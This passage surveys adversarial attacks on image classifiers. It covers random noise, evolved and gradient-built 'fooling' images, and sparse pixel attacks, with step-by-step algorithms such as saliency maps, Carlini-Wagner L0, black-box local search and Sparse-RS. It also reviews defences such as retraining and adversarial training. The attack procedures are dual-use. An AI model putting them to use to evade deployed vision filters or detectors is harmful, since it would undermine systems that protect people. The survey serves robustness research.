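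These changes are conspicuous. If each colour value is altered independently, as the formula implies, 14.25% noise changes at least one of the three values in about 37% of the pixels. But people could still recognise the objects, so Hosseini and colleagues count the noisy pictures as adversarial examples. They needed about three noisy versions per photograph on average, and used the service's answers only to decide when to stop. An attacker willing to use 35% noise from the start probably would not have needed the queries.

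The attack was also easy to undo. When Hosseini and colleagues ran the noisy pictures through a filter that estimates corrupted values from neighbouring pixels before submitting them, the service returned mostly the original labels. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) notes that the service had since become more robust to altered pictures, though rotating a photograph could still change its labels.

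Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, measured how much worse networks are than people at classifying noisy photographs. Five people and three networks sorted greyscale photographs into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, then a patterned mask that limited further processing in the brain. The researchers reduced the contrast to 30% and then added uniform white noise, which changes each pixel by an amount equally likely to be any value up to a fixed limit.

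| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to 0.1 | Noise limit at which accuracy is about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

A noise limit of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels. This noise was more disruptive than usual because the pictures had so little contrast. It lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the networks' accuracy by 46 to 51. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people see the noise as a layer in front of the object, while a network may process it as part of the object's texture.

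Random noise is chosen without using any model, so it isn't tied to a particular one. The same noise caused errors in all three networks, although VGG-16 withstood more of it than AlexNet. Noise can therefore serve as an untargeted attack on many models at once, but it is of little use to an attacker who wants a particular label, because the attacker can't control which wrong label results. At a limit of 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of the pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet did so for 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 63% "dog". These most common labels also changed with the type of distortion.

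In preliminary experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks given extra training on a particular distortion could outperform people on images with that distortion, but that training on uniform noise did not help them with salt-and-pepper noise.

### What errors in noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the square-root relation to work out how close the nearest error must be, given the error rate in noise. Fawzi and colleagues had used it in the opposite direction, starting from the distance to the boundary to work out how much noise a classifier can withstand.

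For a linear model, the error rate fixes the distance exactly. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ and the model mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, then the L2 distance from the image to its nearest error is

−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share μ of the values lie. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy copy of a picture with 3,072 values is 5.54 away. A linear model that correctly labels 99% of these noisy copies therefore still has an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original, which changes each value by about one brightness level on average.

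Deep networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they found the amount of noise that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024, so the distance predicted from one label's error rate can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

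They conclude that networks fail in noise often enough to explain adversarial examples without any strange property of the decision boundary. Removing adversarial examples would therefore take an extremely low error rate in noise. In the linear example, moving the nearest error out to a distance of 0.5 would mean cutting that rate from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Real networks have much higher error rates. After training on noise with σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

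This link between noise and adversarial examples seems to conflict with the 2014 control, in which training on noise gave almost no protection. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to computed perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. The two studies used different networks, noise and data, and MNIST may be a special case. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had made one MNIST network resistant to small computed changes but no better at classifying noisy images, which they attribute to a highly nonlinear decision boundary.

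The link also gives a simple way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made gradients useless to the attacker, without moving the errors further from the original image. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing with noise could have exposed the problem.

### Noise and newer models

Recent studies mostly test vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common distortions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many imperfect pictures. It still lists Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise among the distortions that affect them more. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gaussian noise lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision on MathVista, a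 set of mathematical problems with pictures, from 45.2 to 42.0, while motion blur lowered it to 32.5.

In a broader test, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini's *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) had nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions about pictures with 49 kinds of distortion, including four kinds of noise at three strengths. The models scored between 85% and 91% on the clean pictures. Turning the pictures upside down lowered their scores by 10.3 percentage points on average, more than any of the four kinds of noise did at full strength. Enlarging the pictures by resampling did even more harm, lowering one model's score by 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that noise does less harm because it leaves the spatial layout intact.

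The effect of noise still depends on the model. Strong shot noise, which imitates the grain of photographs taken in low light, lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 by 12.9 points but those of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models by only about 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2017 ones, because the tasks and noise levels differ.

Models can also be as accurate as people but make different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of people, convolutional networks and newer designs on distorted photographs, some with uniform noise. Vision-language models matched people's mistakes most consistently, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

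## Static that a classifier labels as an object

The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues have no underlying photograph, unlike the images with random noise in the previous section. Their 2014 paper is the source of the claim that a neural network can label white noise a lion with certainty.

### A search guided by the network's scores

Nguyen and colleagues searched for these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a stock of candidates and keeps the ones that do best. It needs query access to the network's scores but no gradients. The steps are:

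1. Create pictures whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 255.
2. Show them to the network and store, for each label, the picture with the highest score for that label. This picture is the label's champion.
3. Pick a champion at random, copy it and change some of the copy's numbers at random.
4. Show the copy to the network. If it outscores the champion for any label, it takes that champion's place.
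5. Go back to step 3.

This algorithm, called MAP-Elites, searches for all the labels at once. If an altered copy of the best "lion" picture scores higher for "motorcycle" than any earlier picture, it becomes the best "motorcycle" picture. Searching for one label at a time gave the same results but took more computation.

An ImageNet picture in this experiment had 256 by 256 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for hue, saturation and brightness, or 196,608 in all. At first each number had a 10% chance of changing, so a typical copy differed from its parent in nearly 20,000 of them. The chance halved every 1,000 generations, or batches of new copies, leaving about 19 changes per copy after 10,000 generations. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment in *SPOOF* with 400 pictures per generation. At that size, 20,000 generations take 8 million queries, or 8,000 per label.

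### Static and patterns

A direct encoding stores a picture as a list of separate numbers. Each random change affects one number independently of its neighbours, so the picture still looks like static however long the search runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also used an indirect encoding, in which a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) generates the picture. The CPPN takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The search mutates the CPPN's connections, weights and functions instead of the pixels, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. If the CPPN passes the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve, the left and right halves mirror each other. If it passes the vertical position through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom.

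Nguyen and colleagues had hoped this encoding would produce recognisable pictures. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable objects by choosing which CPPN pictures to breed from. AlexNet's top label for those pictures was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. When the network's score replaced human choice, most results were abstract patterns.

### Results on digits and photographs

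For MNIST, the target was LeNet, which mislabelled only 0.94% of ordinary test digits. Within 50 generations, the search had found static that LeNet labelled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN patterns did equally well. Those labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in the best static image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels was 21.59%, although for 45 labels the best image reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 86.7% when it labelled them correctly and 33.7% when it labelled them wrongly.

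The patterns often contained some feature of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. A few features that set one label apart from the others were enough for a high score, so the images did not need to show the rest of the object. Many images repeated the same feature many times, and removing some of the copies lowered the score slightly. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that networks rely more on local details than on an object's overall structure.

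The 2014 search found a low median confidence for static because it stopped too early. Gupta and colleagues got a similar median, 25.89%, with the original settings. When they allowed 50,000 queries per label, the median for the same kind of network rose to 99.91%. Static that AlexNet labels with near certainty therefore exists for most ImageNet labels.

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent, which requires white-box access. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus very faint Gaussian noise and repeatedly moved the pixels along the gradient of the chosen label's score. This raised the classifier's confidence to 99.99%, but the pictures were still mostly unrecognisable. Shrinking the pixel values and blurring the picture after each step made the objects easier to recognise but generally lowered the confidence.

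### What people see in the static

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as totally unrecognisable to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested this by showing people eight of the static images and a label, and asking which image a machine had given that label. About 81% of the participants matched the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone also noticed that, on very close inspection, each image seemed to contain a small "object", often near the centre.

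However, that 81% is the share of participants who scored above chance, and a participant could do that while getting most of the images wrong. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that participants had matched an average of 2.3 images out of eight, compared with one expected from guessing. In new experiments, people did no better than chance on the MNIST static or on new static that Dujmović and colleagues had made to fool AlexNet and a later network, ResNet-18. Some of the 2014 ImageNet static evidently held faint traces of the object, but a network can label static with high confidence even when it contains no trace that people can use.

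### Plain Gaussian samples

Goodfellow and colleagues replied within weeks that such an elaborate search was "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". They drew every pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and fed the resulting images to several classifiers. They called these inputs "rubbish class examples" and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any label a score above 50%.

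| Classifier | Data | Errors | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax scores | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate score for each label | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Scoring each label separately lets a network reject them all, because the scores don't have to add up to 1, and this helped somewhat. The shallow classifier also made errors, so the problem isn't specific to deep networks. The radial-basis network made no errors, because it scores a label by how close the input is to a stored reference point, and the random samples were far from all of these points.

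The MNIST samples were more extreme than any real picture, though. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and about two thirds of a sample's values fall outside that range. A typical sample has an L2 length of 28, the same as a completely white picture, while a digit is mostly black. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested smoothed noise that stayed within the 0 to 1 range. The top score averaged 46% for their MNIST network and 82.5% for their CIFAR-10 network. When they adjusted each noise picture by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the top score, the average reached 100% on both. Their networks differed from Goodfellow's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some search is useful even on MNIST if the result has to be a valid picture.

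### Why random samples miss most labels

Nguyen and colleagues had the harder task of finding a picture for every label, because a random sample gets whatever label the network is biased towards. Goodfellow's maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST errors "5" and none of them "8". On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network labelled 49.7% of its errors "frog" and none of them "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck".

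Networks differ in which label they assign most often to static. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million white-noise images to another MNIST network, which labelled most of them "8". They also gave a million random patterns to each of seven ImageNet networks. Depending on the network, between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 labels never came up, and two networks gave every pattern the same label. These patterns had some built-in structure and measured only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the networks' training images, so the exact numbers may not hold for full-size white noise.

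To get a chosen label, Goodfellow and colleagues moved the Gaussian sample one gradient step in the direction that raised that label's score. On CIFAR-10, this worked 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for "frog" and "truck", even though no unaltered sample had been classified as a truck. The hardest label was "airplane", at 24.7%, so an attacker can produce any CIFAR-10 label in about four attempts or fewer on average. This method needs the network's weights, whereas the evolutionary search did not.

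Goodfellow and colleagues expected the single step to work less well with more labels, because a step that raises one label's score may also raise another's. The softmax function also requires a larger lead when there are more labels. If all the other labels have equal logits, the chosen label's logit must exceed theirs by 6.8 to score 99% among ten labels, and by 11.5 among 1,000. ImageNet also has many labels for similar animals. Even the CPPN images scored poorly for dogs and cats, possibly because an image that suggests one breed of dog also suggests others. Another possible explanation, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that the network is less overfitted to dogs and cats because ImageNet has so many photographs of them.

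### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that these classifiers are discriminative models, which estimate the probability of each label given a picture. Such a model divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, so every input, including static, falls into one of them. The training photographs occupy only a small part of this space, so a picture can lie deep inside the "lion" region, far from any decision boundary, and still be far from every photograph of a lion.

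The four-pixel model from the introduction, g = x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.4, behaves this way. The altered picture that just crossed the boundary scored only 52% for "dog". A picture of alternating white and black pixels, (1, 0, 1, 0), has g = 3.4 and scores 97%, regardless of whether it resembles any dog. If pixel values could go up to 2, the pattern (2, 0, 2, 0) would score 99.8%.

Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for deep networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is exactly linear within each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Every logit then changes in a straight line, and under a mild condition on the weights, for almost every starting input, the gap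 between the leading label's logit and the others keeps growing, so the leader's softmax score approaches 100%. They also proved that a radial-basis network, by contrast, gives nearly equal scores to all labels far from the training data.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to pictures, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested pictures with values limited to the range from 0 to 1. They multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, which was typically 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then clipped the values to that range. For networks trained on each of four datasets, more than 98% of the clipped pictures still produced confidence above 95%.

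A generative model also estimates how likely the picture itself is, so it could in principle discount a confident label on an improbable picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this remedy but couldn't test it, because the generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet. An early test by Goodfellow and colleagues gave reason to doubt it, as one generative MNIST classifier mislabelled 97.5% of digits altered by the gradient-sign method. Hein and colleagues also cite later work in which generative models assigned high likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of picture.

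### Retraining on fooling images

An older remedy is to add an extra label for rubbish images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images to fool a network, added them to the training data under a new "fooling image" label, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then repeated the search on the new network.

Retraining on fooling images gave no lasting protection on MNIST. The researchers trained 15 networks in succession, adding new fooling images each time, until these made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence on newly evolved images fell to 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

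On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but Nguyen and colleagues had to give the new label for fooling images about seven times as many training images as an ordinary label. They suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also labelled 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures as fooling images, although people could recognise the objects in them. It had apparently learned the general look of CPPN drawings, so these results are weak evidence of how it would treat other meaningless pictures.

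Training on random noise has a similar weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian samples, but adding a gradient-sign step to a sample still fooled it. Hein and colleagues got around this by searching near each noise picture for the version with the highest top score and training the network to give that version equal scores for all labels. The table shows the average top score of their CIFAR-10 networks, which cannot be lower than 10%.

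| Training | Test photographs | Noise | Noise optimised to raise the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| With random noise | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| With worst-case noise | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed between 8.4% and 8.9%. The special training protected better against noise than against photographs of things the classifier had no label for. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different labels, the average top score was 76% with or without the training.

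*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed rubbish class stops confidence in the original labels from growing arbitrarily high, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates far from the training data. Like Hein's theorem, the result concerns inputs at unlimited distances, so it doesn't show how the network treats static within the normal pixel range.

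### Newer models

Gupta and colleagues ran both 2014 searches on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020, which cuts the picture into patches and compares them with one another. They also tried a much simpler search called SPOOF. It starts from a black picture, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps each change that raises the chosen label's score. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

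| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, original length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, 50,000 queries per label | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Patterns, original length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, 50,000 queries per label | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 queries per label | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The newest of the three designs was the easiest to fool with static. The SPOOF images were almost entirely black, with 1% to 4% of their pixels changed. Retraining with a fooling-image label worked against static only for ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. SPOOF still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks with three times as many queries. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which may be why AlexNet's median for patterned images fell only to 84%, when it had fallen to 11.7% in 2014.

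In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) produced meaningless-looking pictures by starting with photographs and altering them more and more while keeping the network's label the same. CIFAR-10 photographs became coloured noise, yet a ResNet-18 network still gave the original label with about 100% confidence. Detectors that look for low confidence caught none of these pictures. A detector that compares the network's internal features with those of ordinary pictures caught all of them, until Borji adapted the attack to account for that detector too. Traces of the object may have survived, since a second network, which Borji used as a rough stand-in for a person, still labelled 49% of the most heavily altered pictures correctly.

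Vision-language models can reply that a picture shows nothing, and some now do so reliably. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions about photographs, but replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer 0.3% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Molmo2-4B had the highest rate, 79.1%. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the later stages of training explain the improvement between the two Qwen generations, but their data can't separate these from other changes.

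*MIRAGE* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested very often described images that nobody had given them, without any sign of uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues searched for static that would fool a particular model, but neither of these studies did, so a model that rejects random noise might still accept noise that an attacker has optimised against it.

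## Changing a small share of the pixels

The attacks described so far change most of the image. Starting in 2015, researchers also built attacks that change only a few pixels. These attacks limit L0, the number of changed pixels, but not the size of each change, so a pixel can become fully black or white.

### Which pixels, and which values

In the four-pixel model from the introduction, the cat picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) has g = −0.5, and the label becomes "dog" once g is above 0. An attacker who may change only one pixel can raise g by at most that pixel's weight times the amount its value can still change.

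| Pixel | Weight | Largest useful change | Rise in g | g afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Fourth | −2 | 0.8 to 0 | 1.6 | +1.1 |

The fourth pixel is the best choice because it has a large weight and its value can change a lot. If no pixel could change by more than 0.1, no single pixel could raise g by more than 0.2, and the label would stay "cat". For a linear model, an attacker who may change k pixels can choose the k pixels that would raise g the most.

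A deep network makes both choices harder. The gradient can't reliably predict the effect of a change as large as turning a pixel from black to white. The effect of one pixel also depends on the others, so the pixels that work best individually may not form the best set. Trying every set is infeasible, since there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels from an MNIST digit.

PGD, the repeated-step attack, works poorly when the number of changed pixels is limited. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, explain that the set of allowed changes is not convex, which means that a point between two allowed changes may break the limit. For example, if the attacker may change only one pixel, brightening either the first or the third by 0.4 is allowed, but the average of those two changes alters both pixels. A simple adaptation called PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step and then cancels all but the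 k largest changes, but it tends to get stuck on a poor set of pixels.

### Ranking pixels by their effect on every label

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues chose pixels using the network's Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. For an MNIST network, it has 7,840 entries, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten labels. It shows how brightening a pixel affects each label separately, whereas the gradient of the loss has only one number per pixel. Papernot and colleagues computed the Jacobian for the logits because the softmax function produces extreme rates.

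For a chosen target label, the attacker works out two numbers for each pixel:

- α, the rate at which the target's logit rises as the pixel gets brighter
- β, the sum of the same rates for all the other labels

The pixel's saliency score is α times the absolute value of β if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise. A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes.

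Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each scores zero alone, the first because it slightly helps the other classes and the second because it slightly hurts the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. Larger groups would offer more such combinations but take longer to search.

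The attack on a digit runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current picture.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available, which is 306,936 pairs at the start, and pick the best.
3. Turn both pixels fully white and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the attack has reached its limit of 14.5% of the pixels, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

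The limit allows 56 rounds, enough to change 112 pixels. Raising the limit hardly improved the success rate. The search is greedy, so it never restores a pixel that turns out to be unhelpful.

Papernot and colleagues tried to make a LeNet network classify each of 30,000 digits as each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 targeted attacks. The attacks succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Each took less than a second. Reaching the label "1" required the most changes. Attacks that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time, which the paper attributes to the loss of information when parts of the digit disappear.

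White specks on a black background are easy to see, so the attack depends on people still being able to read the digit. In an online study, people correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, they identified only 71%. Differences between neighbouring pixels were always larger in the altered digits than in the originals. Papernot and colleagues suggested using this to detect attacks, but saw no reason to assume it would work in other settings.

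Carlini and Wagner criticized the saliency score for treating changes in all logits as equally important. If brightening a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely label by 15, the pixel would score zero, even though the least likely label would not overtake the target. The pair search also becomes impractical for large pictures. A 299-by-299 colour photograph has about 36 billion pairs of values, and the attacker must score them again in every round. Scoring values one at a time made the attack much less successful, so Carlini and Wagner recorded it as failing on every ImageNet photograph.

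### Starting with every pixel and removing the least useful

Carlini and Wagner reversed the process. Their L0 attack begins with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it one pixel at a time:

1. Run the L2 attack, described earlier, on the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient there, to estimate how much that change helped.
3. Return the least helpful pixel to its original value and freeze it.
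4. Repeat until the L2 attack can no longer find a successful change, and keep the last one that worked.

On the four-pixel picture, the L2 attack first changes the pixels by (0.05, −0.05, 0.10, −0.10). The first two changes contribute 0.05 each to g and the other two contribute 0.20 each, so the attacker freezes the first pixel, then the second. The changes to the third and fourth pixels then grow to 0.125 and −0.125. Changing either pixel alone can be enough, so the attacker freezes the third, and the fourth has to darken by 0.25. The finished picture lies on the decision boundary, and its one changed pixel has changed much less than it would have under the saliency-map attack.

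Step 2 matters because a large change to a pixel is not necessarily useful. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels in the finished pictures. The procedure stops when it can remove no more pixels from the set, though a different, smaller set may exist. Each L2 search starts from the previous solution to save time, but the attack still ran 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimised version of the saliency-map attack.

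The table gives the average number of pixels changed.

| Target label | L0 attack, MNIST | Saliency map, MNIST | L0 attack, CIFAR-10 | Saliency map, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 8.5 | 20 | 5.9 | 20 |
| Chosen at random | 16 | 56 | 13 | 58 |
| Hardest for each image | 33 | 180 | 24 | 150 |

In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the saliency-map attack changed an average of 56 pixels to reach a randomly chosen label, compared with 32 in the original paper. The two papers used different networks. Carlini and Wagner also counted an attack as successful no matter how many pixels it changed, so their average includes difficult cases that would have counted as failures under the original paper's limit.

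The L0 attack succeeded on every image, including the ImageNet photographs. On those, it changed an average of 48 pixels, or 0.05% of the picture, when any wrong label would do. It changed 410 pixels to reach a random target label and 5,200 to reach the least likely one.

Another comparison started from a completely black picture. When the saliency-map attack altered it to be classified as each of the ten digits, a person could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5, but none of the digits from the L0 attack were recognisable. A weaker attack can therefore make a network look more sensible than it is, because the extra pixels it changes happen to form part of the digit.

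### Testing pixels one at a time

Both of these attacks need the network's weights. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, replaced the gradient with queries. After some trials with single pixels picked at random, they developed a local search that reads only the score of the correct label and checks whether that label is still in first place. It has the following steps:

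1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Give one of them an extreme value, record the correct label's score and restore the pixel. Do the same for each of the others.
3. Keep the five pixels whose changes lowered the score the most.
4. Alter those five for good, by amounts that keep them within the normal range.
5. If the label is still correct, take all the pixels in a small square around each of the five as the next candidates and return to step 2.

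The attack stops after 150 rounds, so it can alter at most 750 pixels. The squares are about ten pixels wide, which limits each round after the first to about 500 queries. The search skips an altered pixel for the next 30 rounds so that it doesn't keep returning to the same sensitive spot. The test values in step 2 may lie outside the range of a real picture, although the values in the finished image do not. An attacker would have to keep the test values within that range when using a service that accepts only ordinary image files.

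Testing a pixel this way measures the effect of a large change directly, whereas a gradient only predicts it. The results of the two methods still partly overlapped. On ImageNet, the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients included more than 23% of the pixels the search selected, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of the paper, gives fuller results. The share of pixels is an average over the successful attacks.

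| Network and data | Error before | Error after | Pixels changed | Error after one gradient-sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 16.54% | 97.89% | 3.24% | 93.67% |
| Network in Network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 70.69% |
| Network in Network with batch normalisation, MNIST | 0.33% | 91.42% | 2.24% | 1.65% |
| VGG CNN-S, ImageNet | 58.27% | 93.59% | 0.43% | 85.51% |
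| VGG-19, ImageNet | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 85.05% |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals between a network's layers. The changed pixels number about 33 in the first row and 216 in the fourth.

Each network's error before the attack greatly affects how to interpret the ImageNet figures. VGG CNN-S already mislabelled 58.27% of the photographs, and the attack fooled it on about 85% of those it had labelled correctly. For VGG-19, the share was only about 48%, compared with 97% for the first CIFAR-10 network. The gradient-sign step barely affected the MNIST network here, but it had fooled Goodfellow's MNIST networks on most digits, so the settings may explain much of the gap between the two attacks.

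Making the network give a particular wrong label was harder than making it give any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack succeeded on 20.91% of images when the target was "frog" and 71.60% when it was "bird". Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also submitted images from the untargeted attack to modified versions of the network, which mislabelled 25% to 43% of them.

Adversarial training improved resistance to new local-search attacks by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggested that pictures with a few strongly altered pixels are too unlike ordinary pictures for such training to work well. Later results suggest that the choice of training attack was at least part of the problem.

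### Random search with a fixed number of pixels

The local search changes more pixels until it fools the classifier. Later attackers mostly fixed the number of pixels in advance, often at 20 for CIFAR-10 or 50 for ImageNet, and counted how many images they could get misclassified. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found in *Sparse-RS* that a simple random search got more images misclassified than the white-box attacks of the time.

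The attacker picks k pixels at random and sets each colour value to 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours. At each step, the attacker swaps some of the k pixels for others, again with random colours, and submits the new picture. The attacker keeps it only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has shrunk. The attacker swaps many pixels at first and fewer later. Every candidate picture uses all k pixels and the strongest possible colours, since a smaller change has no advantage under the rules.

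Random search can succeed because the attacker doesn't need the best set of pixels. Croce and colleagues proved this for a linear model whose inputs are all either 0 or 1. With 150,528 inputs, the number of values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph, measuring every weight takes about that many queries. But if any 50 of the 10,000 most useful inputs are enough, random search takes under 4,500 queries on average, according to their formula.

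By changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph, with at most 10,000 queries, random search raised the error rate to 98.2% for VGG-16 and 95.8% for ResNet-50. The white-box version of PGD₀ raised the rates to 87.0% and 81.2%, and a white-box attack adapted from the saliency map raised them to 42.6% and 39.6%. With 150 pixels, random search fooled VGG-16 on every photograph it had labelled correctly, using an average of 171 queries.

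Adversarial training against other kinds of change offered limited help. Croce and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way by changing 24 pixels per image. The error rate was 85.7% for the network trained against L2 changes and 81.0% for the one trained against changes with a limited L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

### Training against pixel attacks

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had already tried adversarial training with PGD₀. Zhong and Liu later tested two networks trained this way, letting the attacker change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The networks had robust accuracies of 56.0% and 61.1% against PGD₀ itself, but only 2.4% and 4.5% against stronger attacks, because they had learned to resist PGD₀ in particular.

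Zhong and Liu designed a stronger white-box attack, sparse-PGD, which gives every pixel a value and a separate selection score, and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. The attacker updates both with gradients, and draws new random scores if the attack is still failing and the selection has stayed the same for three steps. One version adjusts only the selected pixels' values at each step, while the other also adjusts the values of unselected pixels in case they are selected later.

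They then combined both versions with Sparse-RS in a test called sparse-AutoAttack. The three attacks run one after another for up to 10,000 steps each, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls sparse-AutoAttack the most powerful sparse attack, and it became the usual test of resistance to pixel changes.

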